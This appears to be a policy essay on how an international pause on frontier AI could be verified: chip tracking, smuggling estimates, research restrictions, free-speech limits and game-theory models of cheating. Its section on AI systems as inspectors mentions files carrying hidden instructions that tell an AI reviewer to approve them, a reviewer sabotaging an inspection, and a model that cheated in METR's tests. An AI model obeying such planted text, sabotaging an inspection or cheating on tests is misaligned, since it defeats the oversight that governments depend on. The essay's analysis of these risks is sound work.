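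Inspectors could count chips as they left the factories and track them to monitored sites. Secret factories might become possible if much simpler chips were enough for dangerous training. But Koopmanschap and Barten think such a factory would still be larger and easier to find than the clusters inspectors would have to look for by then.

If governments controlled every new chip, they would have to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began.

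### Searching for existing chips

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's figure of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them, but it has located facilities holding only about 3 million, or 15 percent of the total. It looked for large, visible sites, so governments that searched for all sites would find more. Of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China. The rest belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think better records could account for many of these chips, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

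Such counts quickly go out of date. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the chips it makes for Google, equivalent to 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI.

Satellite images are most useful for finding large sites. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are unusual for a building of only 2,000 square meters. A cluster of 1,000 can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and a cluster of 100 fits in a 12-meter container. Joshua Clymer built a program to find data centers in satellite images. In his sample, it recognized every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four sites below that.

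Electricity records are also less useful for finding small sites. The world has an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to visit. But it has 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, and millions of other American businesses use about that much power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) therefore recommends tracking chips rather than looking for data centers.

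Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that governments could find most clusters of at least 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody was trying to hide them. They can't rule out that clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 would stay hidden if someone actively concealed them, although they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

Hiding chips also leaves traces. An owner could generate electricity on site to avoid conspicuous power lines, but diesel generators for 10,000 chips would need about one tank truck of fuel a day, according to the essay on Yudkowsky and Soares's website. For 200,000 chips, they would need 20. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest using information from suppliers, since data centers need many specialized parts besides chips. They expect inspectors to have trouble finding underwater sites and other well-hidden facilities with good security.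 A government may also refuse to let a rival's inspectors into its military bases, even if it has no secret AI project there.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the limit of 10,000 is uncertain, because it comes from a single analysis of public information. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, especially if whistleblowers help them. But recognizing a data center in an image is easier than finding one in a large country. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI says that many data centers below 100 megawatts could together hold a lot of computing power, and that some sites are too obscure to appear in news reports or databases.

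The power needed for a given amount of computing also varies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives 27 megawatts for the 16,000 H100s that trained Llama 3. At that rate, 10,000 would use 17 megawatts and be easier to find. More efficient chips make computing harder to find, since more of it fits into a site of the same size. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave out consumer graphics cards, and they don't consider how the United States and China would check each other's searches.

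### What a hidden cluster could train

How much a missed cluster matters depends on what its owner could train with it. Suppose each H100 again runs at 40 percent of its peak, or 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The training time in seconds is then

T = C / (4 × 10¹⁴ × N)

where C is the number of operations in the training run and N is the number of chips. With 10,000 chips, a run of 10²⁴ operations, the most that the MIRI draft treaty would allow, takes 250,000 seconds, or about three days. The table compares this with the rough estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ operations for GPT-6 Astra.

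| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Time for 5 × 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | 7 hours | 5 months |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | 3 days | 4 years |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | 1 month | 40 years |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | 10 months | 400 years |
| 16 | 0.016 megawatts | 5 years | 2,500 years |

A cluster of 1,000 chips would break the draft's limit in a month, and satellites could easily miss it. But it could not repeat Astra's training in any useful time. A cheating country would need about 100,000 hidden chips to do that within a few months.

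Small clusters would matter more if a dangerous model already existed. Barnett points out that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few.

### How better algorithms lower the bar

These training times assume today's methods, and better algorithms will shorten them. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, it falls a hundredfold in

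t = log 100 / log r

years. At threefold a year, work that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need 10²² after about four years. At sixfold, this would take about two and a half years. A project that would take 16 H100s five years with today's methods would then take them 18 days.

Estimates of the yearly improvement range from about threefold to 60-fold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates in which the compute needed halves every six to eight months, which means it falls 2.8-fold to fourfold a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives about 3.5-fold. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI considers tenfold or more possible, but stresses that all the estimates depend on limited data and doubtful statistical assumptions.

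The 60-fold estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which compares models that reached a given capability with less training compute than any model before them. The estimate is an average across capability levels, weighted by the author's judgment. The median is 16-fold, which the author preferred in the LessWrong discussion because outliers affect it less. At 60-fold a year, the drop from 10²⁴ to 10²² would take 13 months.

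The results can vary widely even within one method. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models trained with similar amounts of compute and finds that their capability rises by anywhere from 0.1 to 1.6 points a year on its scale.

The owner of a small hidden cluster might benefit less than these averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that two changes could account for most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023: the switch to transformers, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both help more in larger training runs. If future improvements also depend on scale, small clusters will become dangerous more slowly. But better data also reduces the compute needed, and someone with a small cluster could use data others had already prepared.

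Scher and colleagues warn that if these trends continued long enough, ordinary home computers would become dangerous. They doubt governments could monitor these computers and think it would be wrong to try. This is one reason their draft also restricts research. If such restrictions slowed the improvement to 20 percent a year, a hundredfold drop would take about 25 years.

### Training across many sites

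A developer might also avoid detection by dividing a training run among several small sites. Chips in a large run normally exchange results through very fast connections inside one data center. Newer methods let groups of chips work separately for longer and exchange less data. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) concludes that developers could use such methods to get around limits on cluster size, though training would be less efficient. It recommends chip registries and whistleblower programs in response.

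The largest models trained over the internet by the end of 2025 used about a thousandth of the compute of frontier models, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Their compute had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that this will happen before 2030. It thinks the technical problems can be solved, but it expects small companies and volunteers to struggle to gather enough chips.

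A government that had already hidden a large number of chips would not have this problem. A project far behind the frontier can also still be close to a low legal limit. The largest of these runs used about 6 × 10²³ operations, more than half the limit in the MIRI draft.

### What export controls have achieved

The best practical evidence on controlling AI chips comes from American export controls. The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's AI computing power and 3 percent of the world's.

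Epoch AI made this estimate in two ways. It first added up the chips that prosecutors or journalists alleged had gone missing or been sent to China, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Adjusting for false allegations and undiscovered smuggling gave a median of 530,000. That result depends heavily on the share of smuggling that has been discovered, which Epoch AI puts anywhere between 10 and 80 percent. The second method multiplied the number of sellers in China's gray market by their probable sales and gave 700,000. The two methods share some evidence, so their agreement supports the estimate less than it would if they were independent.

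Earlier estimates were lower but also had wide ranges. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. It also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Sellers' claims implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s, although CNAS (2025) calls these data patchy and probably unreliable.

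Trade records provide separate evidence. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes the gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

In the largest chip-smuggling case prosecutors have brought, the Justice Department accuses employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of sending $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a company that passed them on to China. The indictment specifically alleges that $510 million worth of servers reached China in April and May 2025, though Epoch AI allows that some of the chips may never have arrived. Epoch also notes that detecting smugglers is easier than intercepting their shipments, because one arrest can reveal many earlier sales. An inspector under a treaty would still have to find out where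 the chips from those sales went.

Some chips are missing, and no legal charges explain where they went. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Epoch AI. C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, describes Megaspeed's ownership as opaque and possibly linked to China. It also thinks public records almost certainly understate how many chips reach China illegally (C4ADS, 2026).

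Small purchases can be hard to notice too. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and mid-January 2026, often as part of much larger orders. That is too few chips to affect frontier AI development, but an inspector enforcing a limit of 16 H100-equivalents would need to know about them.

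Despite the smuggling, the controls seem to have left Chinese developers with much less computing power than American ones. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, says about 75 percent of the world's AI compute is in the United States. Epoch AI's smuggling figures imply that China had about 9 percent at the end of 2025. Chinese manufacturers can't yet make up the difference. David Feith, in a Hudson Institute analysis, cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 1 to 2 percent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. The security expert Dmitri Alperovitch told a congressional committee that compute, rather than talent, data or money, limits competitors in AI. He was arguing about how to win the race with China, but a halt that relied on controlling chips would depend on the same claim.

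Epoch AI nevertheless estimates that Chinese models are only about seven months behind American ones. The controls were never meant to stop all Chinese AI development, and they generally let Chinese companies rent restricted chips in other countries. They also changed repeatedly. In April 2025, the United States began requiring licenses for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules, then lifted this restriction in July. It is therefore hard to say how far behind Chinese developers would be under strict and consistent controls.

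A treaty that included China would have a large advantage over export controls, because the Chinese government would have to look for smuggled AI chips itself. Selling them is legal within China, so American investigators get little help there. But enforcement would also have to be much more complete. If 1 percent of the estimated 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents ended up in one secret cluster, that cluster could perform 10²⁴ operations in less than five days.

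Better tracking could reduce future smuggling. A chip can show roughly where it is by how quickly it responds to servers at known locations, but IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* points out that this method reveals little while chips are in transit or storage. Barnett wants new chips to stop working unless they can securely report their location. He also suggests limiting direct sales to small buyers, who could rent computing power from large data centers instead. Neither measure would find chips that smugglers have already delivered.

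## Restricting research that needs few chips

A limit on chips would still allow a lot of AI research. Someone with a single server of eight H100s can test new training methods, and inspectors who might miss a cluster of 1,000 chips are very unlikely to find that server. Each method that works reduces the number of chips needed for dangerous training. The MIRI draft treaty restricts research for this reason, but enforcing this means monitoring people and their ideas as well as hardware.

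### How much computing a new method takes

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used in training Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and adds up the compute used for the experiments in each original paper. Scher's figure, that about half of the innovations took fewer than eight H100-equivalents, comes from this list. The list includes the transformer, whose inventors reported experiments totaling about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, which one H100 running at 40 percent of its peak could do in 28 hours.

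These totals leave out failed experiments and most of the later tests in larger models, so the research used more compute than they show. On the other hand, researchers with plenty of chips had little reason to use less. The compute used, measured in operations, is rising about 2.5-fold a year. If the trend continues, the typical innovation of 2028 will need around 1,000 H100s, and a strict chip limit would then block more of this research than it would today.

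*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* provides the best evidence that small clusters matter less. It compared transformers with LSTMs, the older design they replaced. An LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Most later improvements gave small gains that were about equal at every size tested. By the paper's estimate, all the progress from 2012 to 2023 improved the efficiency of small training runs by a factor of less than 100, while earlier research had put the overall gain at 22,000-fold. The tested models had at most 29 million parameters, so the conclusions about large models are extrapolations.

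The two findings are compatible. The transformer took little compute to discover, but it helped most in large training runs. Under a ban, someone with eight chips might find a valuable method, but would need many more chips to confirm that it worked at scale and get its full benefit. Secret research on a small cluster is therefore most dangerous if the researcher works for a state that has a large cluster, or could get one later.

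DeepSeek-V3 is an example of how far better methods can stretch a limited supply of chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that its training took 2.8 million chip-hours, while a comparable Llama model took 30.8 million on better chips. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figures. The company's chief executive has also said that its problem is the ban on chip shipments rather than money, so the shortage evidently still hurt the company.

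### What inspectors could check

Scher lists 28 ways to verify that nobody is doing forbidden research. He expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence gathering to work best against secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests similar rewards for reporting AI research, along with asylum for the whistleblower's family. These incentives would threaten any company or state project with hundreds of employees. They would probably miss a project run by three friends who all believed in their work, or one where AI systems did nearly everything. A government that built a secret project would also be unlikely to pay a fine, so the reward for exposing it would need another source of money.

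Inspectors could also interview researchers, as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. Interviews would work fairly well on company employees and academics, because inspectors could compare their accounts. Scher suggests that a researcher's own government might oversee the interview to prevent mistreatment, but someone working on that government's secret project would be very unlikely to confess in front of its officials. Polygraphs might give inspectors a reason to investigate further, but scientists have not established that they are reliable.

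The same convention lets a member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, and that country has no right to refuse. No member has ever used this power. For AI research, an international judge could approve such searches. The searches might succeed against a company or a university group, since researchers usually keep records of their ideas and experiments. But inspectors would need a tip about where to look, and a state could move eight chips in a van and wipe the drives before the inspectors arrived.

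Governments could station auditors inside the companies that inspectors already know about. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Auditors at OpenAI or DeepSeek would make it hard to hide a large forbidden project there, but they would miss a project run elsewhere and might miss a few employees who developed an idea at home. Scher also considers monitoring software on work computers and secured offices where researchers cannot bring their own devices.

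Reviewing papers before publication would mostly catch honest mistakes. A university group might submit a result without realizing it was forbidden, and reviewers could hold it back before others copied it. Someone who never intended to publish would avoid the review. Requiring researchers to register their plans would have the same weakness, although anyone who skipped registration could no longer claim a violation was accidental.

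Monitoring known chips could catch companies and academics who ran forbidden experiments on them. Power use and memory traffic can help distinguish training a model from running one, but a forbidden experiment may look much like a permitted one. Scher is more hopeful about checking the large training runs that remain legal. If inspectors reviewed the code for unfamiliar methods, a state that had developed such a method on a small secret cluster could not openly use it on a large monitored cluster. The check would fail if the state also had a large hidden cluster.

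Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, a response to the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause, claims that violations would be nearly impossible to detect without a whistleblower. This is probably about right for an experiment on eight chips, but it is too pessimistic about frontier training runs, which need enormous buildings.

### How much the law would deter

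A ban on research would therefore depend heavily on people obeying it. Scher speculates, without giving a calculation, that criminal penalties would leave 1 to 10 percent of the effort. Yudkowsky and Soares are more optimistic, guessing on their book's website that making it illegal to publish clever new algorithms would deter perhaps 99.9 percent of people and nearly all corporations (If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Why a research ban?*). If 99.9 percent of 30,000 frontier researchers obeyed a ban, 30 would continue, compared with 300 to 3,000 on Scher's guess.

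Suppose better algorithms now cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, and that this rate is proportional to research effort. With 10 percent of today's effort, a hundredfold reduction would take about 42 years instead of four. With 1 percent, it would take more than 400. Progress would probably slow less than this, because the remaining researchers could concentrate on the most promising ideas and use AI systems to do some of the work. They might also include a state's best scientists, who would have little reason to fear prison because their government would protect them.

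### AI systems as inspectors

Scher expects automated checks to work best at known organizations. An AI system could read all of a company's code, experiment logs and research documents and report only apparent violations, such as a new training algorithm, so human inspectors would not have to see the company's other secrets. States would use the system under rules they had agreed on, which would let one AI system lawfully hold back others. It would not need to attack anything, because courts and police could act on its reports.

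The inspectors would have to be sure that the AI reviewed everything, and that the company had not given it a harmless version of the code. The AI would also have to be good at recognizing new methods and hard to fool. A company might hide instructions in its files that told the AI to approve them. The AI could also sabotage the inspection. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in METR's tests, so governments could not assume that a capable model would report honestly.

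The United States and China would also have to agree on which AI to use. China might fear that an American system would steal its companies' secrets, while the United States might fear that a Chinese one would ignore Chinese violations. Each country could supply its own AI reviewer, and both could run on a sealed computer that released only short reports. If either reported a violation, human inspectors would investigate. But a dishonest reviewer could raise false alarms to get inspectors into a rival's laboratory.

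Even unintentional errors by an automated reviewer could cause trouble. Suppose it checks a million code changes a month, ten of which are violations. If it catches nine of the ten but wrongly reports one in every 1,000 harmless changes, inspectors will receive about 1,009 reports, of which nine are correct. Investigating them all would expose many of the secrets that automated review was supposed to protect. A second reviewer that made different mistakes could remove many false alarms, but governments would then have to decide which reviewer to follow when the two disagreed.

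A system that can recognize a valuable new training method could probably help someone invent one. Governments that used such a system to detect restricted research would need to keep it from doing that research, and keep others from stealing the system. Scher considers allowing monitored chips to run only approved models, and limiting code to 5 percent of new models' training data. But nobody can yet establish the upper limit of what a model can do. Technical locks meant to prevent unapproved use of films and software also have a poor record.

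Monitoring AI systems would raise fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. It would still do nothing about models running on hidden chips.

### Surveillance and a long ban

Inspecting known organizations would not be enough if people could build dangerous AI on ordinary computers. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom examines what it would take to survive if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. In that scenario, Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would have had trouble persuading colleagues to keep the discovery secret without telling them what it was. If the government had then banned physics, people would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. Bostrom therefore considers censorship "at best a stopgap measure".

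Bostrom hypothesizes that some level of technology would almost certainly devastate civilization unless states became much better at policing individuals and cooperating with one another. If anyone could make a weapon of mass destruction, police would have to stop people while they were still preparing to use it. He describes a system in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. AI software watches the recordings, and officers investigate anything suspicious. He calculates that this would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1 percent of the world's economic output.

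Bostrom acknowledges that such surveillance could protect despots or help an intolerant majority suppress other opinions, and he doesn't judge whether the benefits would outweigh these risks. He told Cherwell, Oxford's student newspaper, that his paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance".

AI research does not yet fit his example, because a new algorithm is not dangerous without many chips, and governments can watch the chips instead of the whole population. The tags also might not help much, since a person improving an algorithm looks much like anyone else at a computer. But better algorithms could eventually make home computers dangerous, so some critics of a long pause conclude that it would require a worldwide police state. Yudkowsky and Soares also think that controls would then become onerous and fail sooner.

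Others reply that ordinary regulation has held back whole industries without a police state. No American nuclear reactor begun after 1978 entered service until 2023, largely because regulation and rising costs had made new plants uneconomic. When a field becomes illegal or unprofitable, investors and talented people move to other work. Research doesn't necessarily move abroad, since few places have the money and skilled people it needs. On this view, algorithms would improve much more slowly during a ban, so home computers might not become dangerous for a very long time.

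The comparison is more convincing for company research than for small secret projects. A nuclear plant is expensive, easy to see and often unprofitable, while a better algorithm may be cheap to develop and very profitable. The historical examples also cover only about 50 years. For a ban to last for centuries, each new generation would have to believe it was worth keeping, although a police state would also need loyal officials in each generation.

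### Encryption as a weapon

The United States has tried before to restrict research that was easy to copy. In 1954, it put cryptography, the science of secret codes, in the same legal category as weapons, which made it a crime to send encryption technology abroad without a license. This restriction was practical while governments and armies were the main users of encryption.

In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for two people to communicate secretly without first exchanging a key. A practical system called RSA followed, and businesses later needed strong encryption for trade over the internet. American export rules forced companies to sell weaker versions of their software abroad. Opponents printed encryption algorithms in books and on T-shirts, and the programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program online. In 1993, the Clinton administration proposed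 the Clipper chip, which would have provided strong encryption but let police read messages with a court order. The administration gave up the plan in 1996, after companies, scientists and civil liberties groups objected.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued the government after it told him that he needed a license to publish an encryption program he had written. A federal court ruled in 1996 that the program's source code, the version people can read, was a form of speech. An appeals court later declined to extend this protection to object code, which only instructs a machine. In 2000, another appeals court also protected source code, but held that judges could consider what the code does when deciding whether the government may regulate it. The Supreme Court never settled the question. Also in 2000, the government removed most restrictions on exporting commercial and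 open-source encryption.

American encryption controls weakened many products sold abroad, but they didn't keep the methods secret. AI algorithms are just as easy to copy and have even more commercial uses. But a treaty would apply in many countries, whereas the encryption controls could not stop foreign researchers from publishing.

### Knowledge that is born secret

The Atomic Energy Act's "born secret" rule goes further. It automatically makes nuclear weapon designs secret, even if a private citizen works one out without seeing any classified documents.

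The main test of this rule was the 1979 case against *The Progressive* over Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb. Morland and his editor argued that the information was already public. The physicist Hans Bethe testified for the government that important parts of it were not.

The judge, Warren (1979), sided with the government in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*. He accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement by following the article, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid mistakes and get the bomb sooner. He also thought wrongly stopping the article would do serious but correctable harm to freedom of the press, while wrongly allowing it could lead to nuclear war. He believed his order would be the first of its kind in American history.

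The government did not keep the secret for long. The Progressive's *Wrestling with Leviathan* reports that the government admitted it had mistakenly declassified scores of documents at least as sensitive and had put them on public library shelves. The government also obtained an order to stop a newspaper at Berkeley from printing a letter about the case by Chuck Hansen, a nuclear hobbyist. Another newspaper published the letter, and the government dropped the case. The Progressive ran Morland's article in November, about eight months after the first court order.

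The born-secret rule, in force since 1946, is probably only part of the reason that just nine countries have nuclear weapons. Making enriched uranium or plutonium is difficult even for those who know how a bomb works. Someone who already had the necessary chips would face no similar obstacle after learning a secret training method.

### Limits from free speech

A similar rule for AI research would be hard to defend in American courts. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, probably covers training algorithms but not a model's trained parameters. People write algorithms and discuss them with one another, while the parameters are machine instructions that nobody can read as an argument. Academic research would have strong protection, and commercial research perhaps somewhat less.

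Banning researchers from publishing would be a prior restraint, meaning the government stops speech before it happens. Courts presume this is unconstitutional unless the speech would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm. Publishing a new training method would seldom meet this test, because someone would still have to use the method to train a dangerous model. Judge Warren accepted a similarly indirect danger in 1979, but his case involved a known weapon and a specific law, and one trial judge's ruling is a weak precedent.

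Mark and Scher think Congress would have to give an agency clear authority to classify AI research. Under normal procedures, reviews and public comments on a new rule could take seven months to a year, not counting the time to write it. By then the method might be public. Congress could shorten the process, and some exceptions already exist for emergencies and military matters. Prosecuting people who broke the rule would also be awkward, since a trial could reveal more of the secret. For this reason, American officials have often dealt with leaks of classified information outside court.

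A ban on experiments would be easier to defend in court than a ban on publications. According to Mark and Scher, the First Amendment does not cover hardware, so Congress could limit what people do with AI chips with less legal risk. But researchers could still work out ideas on paper and publish them, and someone in a country without a ban could run the experiments.

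## Why parties to a ban would cheat or withdraw

A government that joins a ban may still gain by breaking it. The table shows the choice for two countries, A and B, with hypothetical payoffs from *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026). Each cell gives A's payoff, then B's.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| A races | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

If country B pauses, country A gets 3.2 from racing and 2.5 from pausing. If B races, A gets 1.0 from racing and 0.6 from pausing. Racing is therefore better for A whatever B does. B faces the same payoffs, so both countries race and get 1.0, although each would have got 2.5 if both had paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

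The payoffs depend on how dangerous governments think a race is. Gan assumes a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if both countries pause, 20 percent if one races and 40 percent if both do. If one country racing were enough to raise the chance to 40 percent, the payoff from racing against a paused rival would be only 2.2, and neither country would want to break a pause that the other was keeping. But if one country raced, the other would still do better by racing too. With these numbers, a country should pause only if it thinks the other is at least two-thirds likely to be pausing, and inspections could give it that confidence.

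Even if governments are less afraid, a pause can hold when they can detect each other's cheating. In the original table, a country that breaks out, meaning it returns to forbidden development, gets a payoff of 3.2 only if its rival keeps waiting. If the rival always notices in time and restarts its own work, the cheater gets 1.0, which is worse than complying. This deters cheating only if the rival is willing to restart, and extreme danger can make it less willing. At the highest risk Gan considers, a race ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time. For the first six months of a pause at that risk, the leading country would rather keep waiting than respond to a breakout, so inspections alone could not deter one.

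### The number of competitors

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled a race among several teams in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a random level of skill and chooses how careful to be. Care slows a team, so the team with the highest skill minus care wins. The winner's level of care, s, is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. A team values its own safe AI at 1, a rival's safe AI at 1 − e and a disaster at 0, so e measures enmity between the teams.

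Suppose every team knows the others' skill, and the best team leads the second by Δ. The second team can win by lowering its care to just under s − Δ, which gives it a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. It therefore holds back as long as

s ≤ Δ / e

so a leader with a small lead can't afford to be very careful. More teams usually mean a smaller lead. If skill is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and e is 1, the average lead among n teams is 1/(n + 1). The chance of disaster is then 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five.

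Extra teams also raise the risk if no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. But if each team knows only its own skill, extra teams can lower the risk when skill matters much more than cutting corners. Only the weaker teams then take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

The model is about carelessness in a race and doesn't include a treaty. Still, it implies that if an agreement left only a few projects standing, its collapse would be less dangerous. Surprisingly, teams in the model also take more risks when they know more about one another's skill. This is a reason to be careful about publishing exactly how close the paused projects are to one another, but not a reason to hide whether a rival is keeping a pause.

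### Why time works against a pause

Gan adds time to the payoff table. In his model, a follower six months behind the leader advances through its own research and by copying. Copying closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows down as the follower gets closer and has less left to copy. If the follower's own research runs at a steady speed a, copying closes a share δ of the gap each month, and the gap is G when the leader halts, the follower catches up in

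T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

months. For a follower six months behind to need 12 months, copying has to supply about 80 percent of its progress at the start.

If both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same but the number of chips keeps growing. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that this doubles a country's research capacity every year. A follower that breaks out later therefore needs less time to catch up, which shortens the response window, the time the leader has to discover the breakout and act on it. The table shows how much monitoring is needed to deter the follower, measured as the number of times inspectors would expect to discover cheating over 100 months of it.

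| Months into the pause | Response window | Discoveries needed per 100 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 3.2 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 3.7 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 4.5 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 5.4 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 6.7 |

Monitoring also costs money, and neither country will pay more for inspections than the 1.5 it gains from cooperation (2.5 rather than 1.0). At Gan's assumed cost, that pays for at most 5.6 discoveries per 100 months, which is enough to deter cheating only while the response window is at least 6.89 months. The window falls below this in month 18.9 of the pause, and from then on the inspections needed to deter cheating cost more than the agreement is worth to either country.

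If monitoring cost half as much, a window of 3.45 months would be enough, and cooperation could continue until month 31.8. By then, only about four months of Gan's three-year pause would remain, so a cheater would no longer have time to catch up before the scheduled restart. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries would need a window of almost 14 months, but they start with 12, so they could not agree.

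Even successful deterrence would leave a large risk. At the minimum level of monitoring, inspectors would discover only 32 percent of breakouts in time, so a country that tried one would succeed about two times in three. Complying is still the better choice because a failed breakout would be so damaging, but a government that valued dominance more than Gan assumes might take the chance.

The dates follow from assumptions and are not forecasts. Gan chose the payoffs, the cost of monitoring and the growth of compute, and he set the leader's own window for cheating at 12 months. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), where they are judgments rather than measurements. Gan also assumes that the leader can restart instantly. Cooperation would end in month 10.9 if restarting took two months, or if compute doubled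 every three months instead of six.

The direction of the effect is more reliable than the dates, because a secret project with more chips will generally move faster. But the extra speed matters only if a temporary lead is valuable. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to reach AI that surpasses top human experts. A treaty could also slow secret projects by limiting how many new chips factories make.

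### Plan A

The best-known proposal for a long pause is *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress. The plan aims to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In the plan, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, let AI advance under inspection until it matches top human experts in 2035, and then pause for five years while AI systems at that level work on alignment.

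*Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the project, describes how the deal would work without trust. Both governments would control the supply of new chips, find the existing ones and move them to data centers that the other could audit. The planners expect to find 98.5 percent of existing chips. They calculate that a country using the remaining 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

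The AI Futures Project gives a covert project in this scenario less than a 10 percent chance of winning and concludes that it would not be worth trying. This is plausible if a country caught cheating would lose a lot. On Gan's payoffs, a 10 percent chance of getting 3.2 instead of 2.5 adds 0.07 to the expected payoff. A 5 percent chance of being caught and falling back to 1.0 would more than cancel that gain. One reader replied that China would benefit from signing and cheating even if its secret project failed, because the deal would slow America. But the deal would also slow China's declared projects, which would have nearly all of its chips.

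Gan's time limit on cooperation is a bigger problem for the plan, because a five-year pause is far longer than cooperation lasts in any of his examples. The two countries would also be close to equal, since the plan would make the same AI systems available to both. For equal countries, Gan's result depends on how long a lead a secret project would need for it to be decisive. If it would need a year, cooperation lasts until month 12.4, and if it would need 18 months, until month 22.8. In the one-year case, his formula gives a response window of about 16 days by the end of a five-year pause.

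That result assumes compute would grow about 1,000-fold during the pause. Plan A would let the two governments prevent that growth, but its economic promises depend on rapid growth in compute. It would pay each American a yearly dividend tied to computing power, rising from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. The new chips would be in audited buildings, where secret training would be difficult, but a government could still seize the buildings on its own territory and expel the auditors. Gan's example also begins with less advanced AI than the pause in Plan A does, so its numbers apply only roughly to Plan A.

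The pause would last longer if both countries had to do the same safety research and inspectors checked it, because complying would be safer and cheating less attractive. In Gan's main example, this extends cooperation from month 18.9 to month 25.5. Cheaper monitoring matters even more when the two countries are nearly equal. A follower with as much compute as the leader could close a six-month gap in 4.4 months. That is too short for an agreement at the baseline monitoring cost, but long enough at half that cost.

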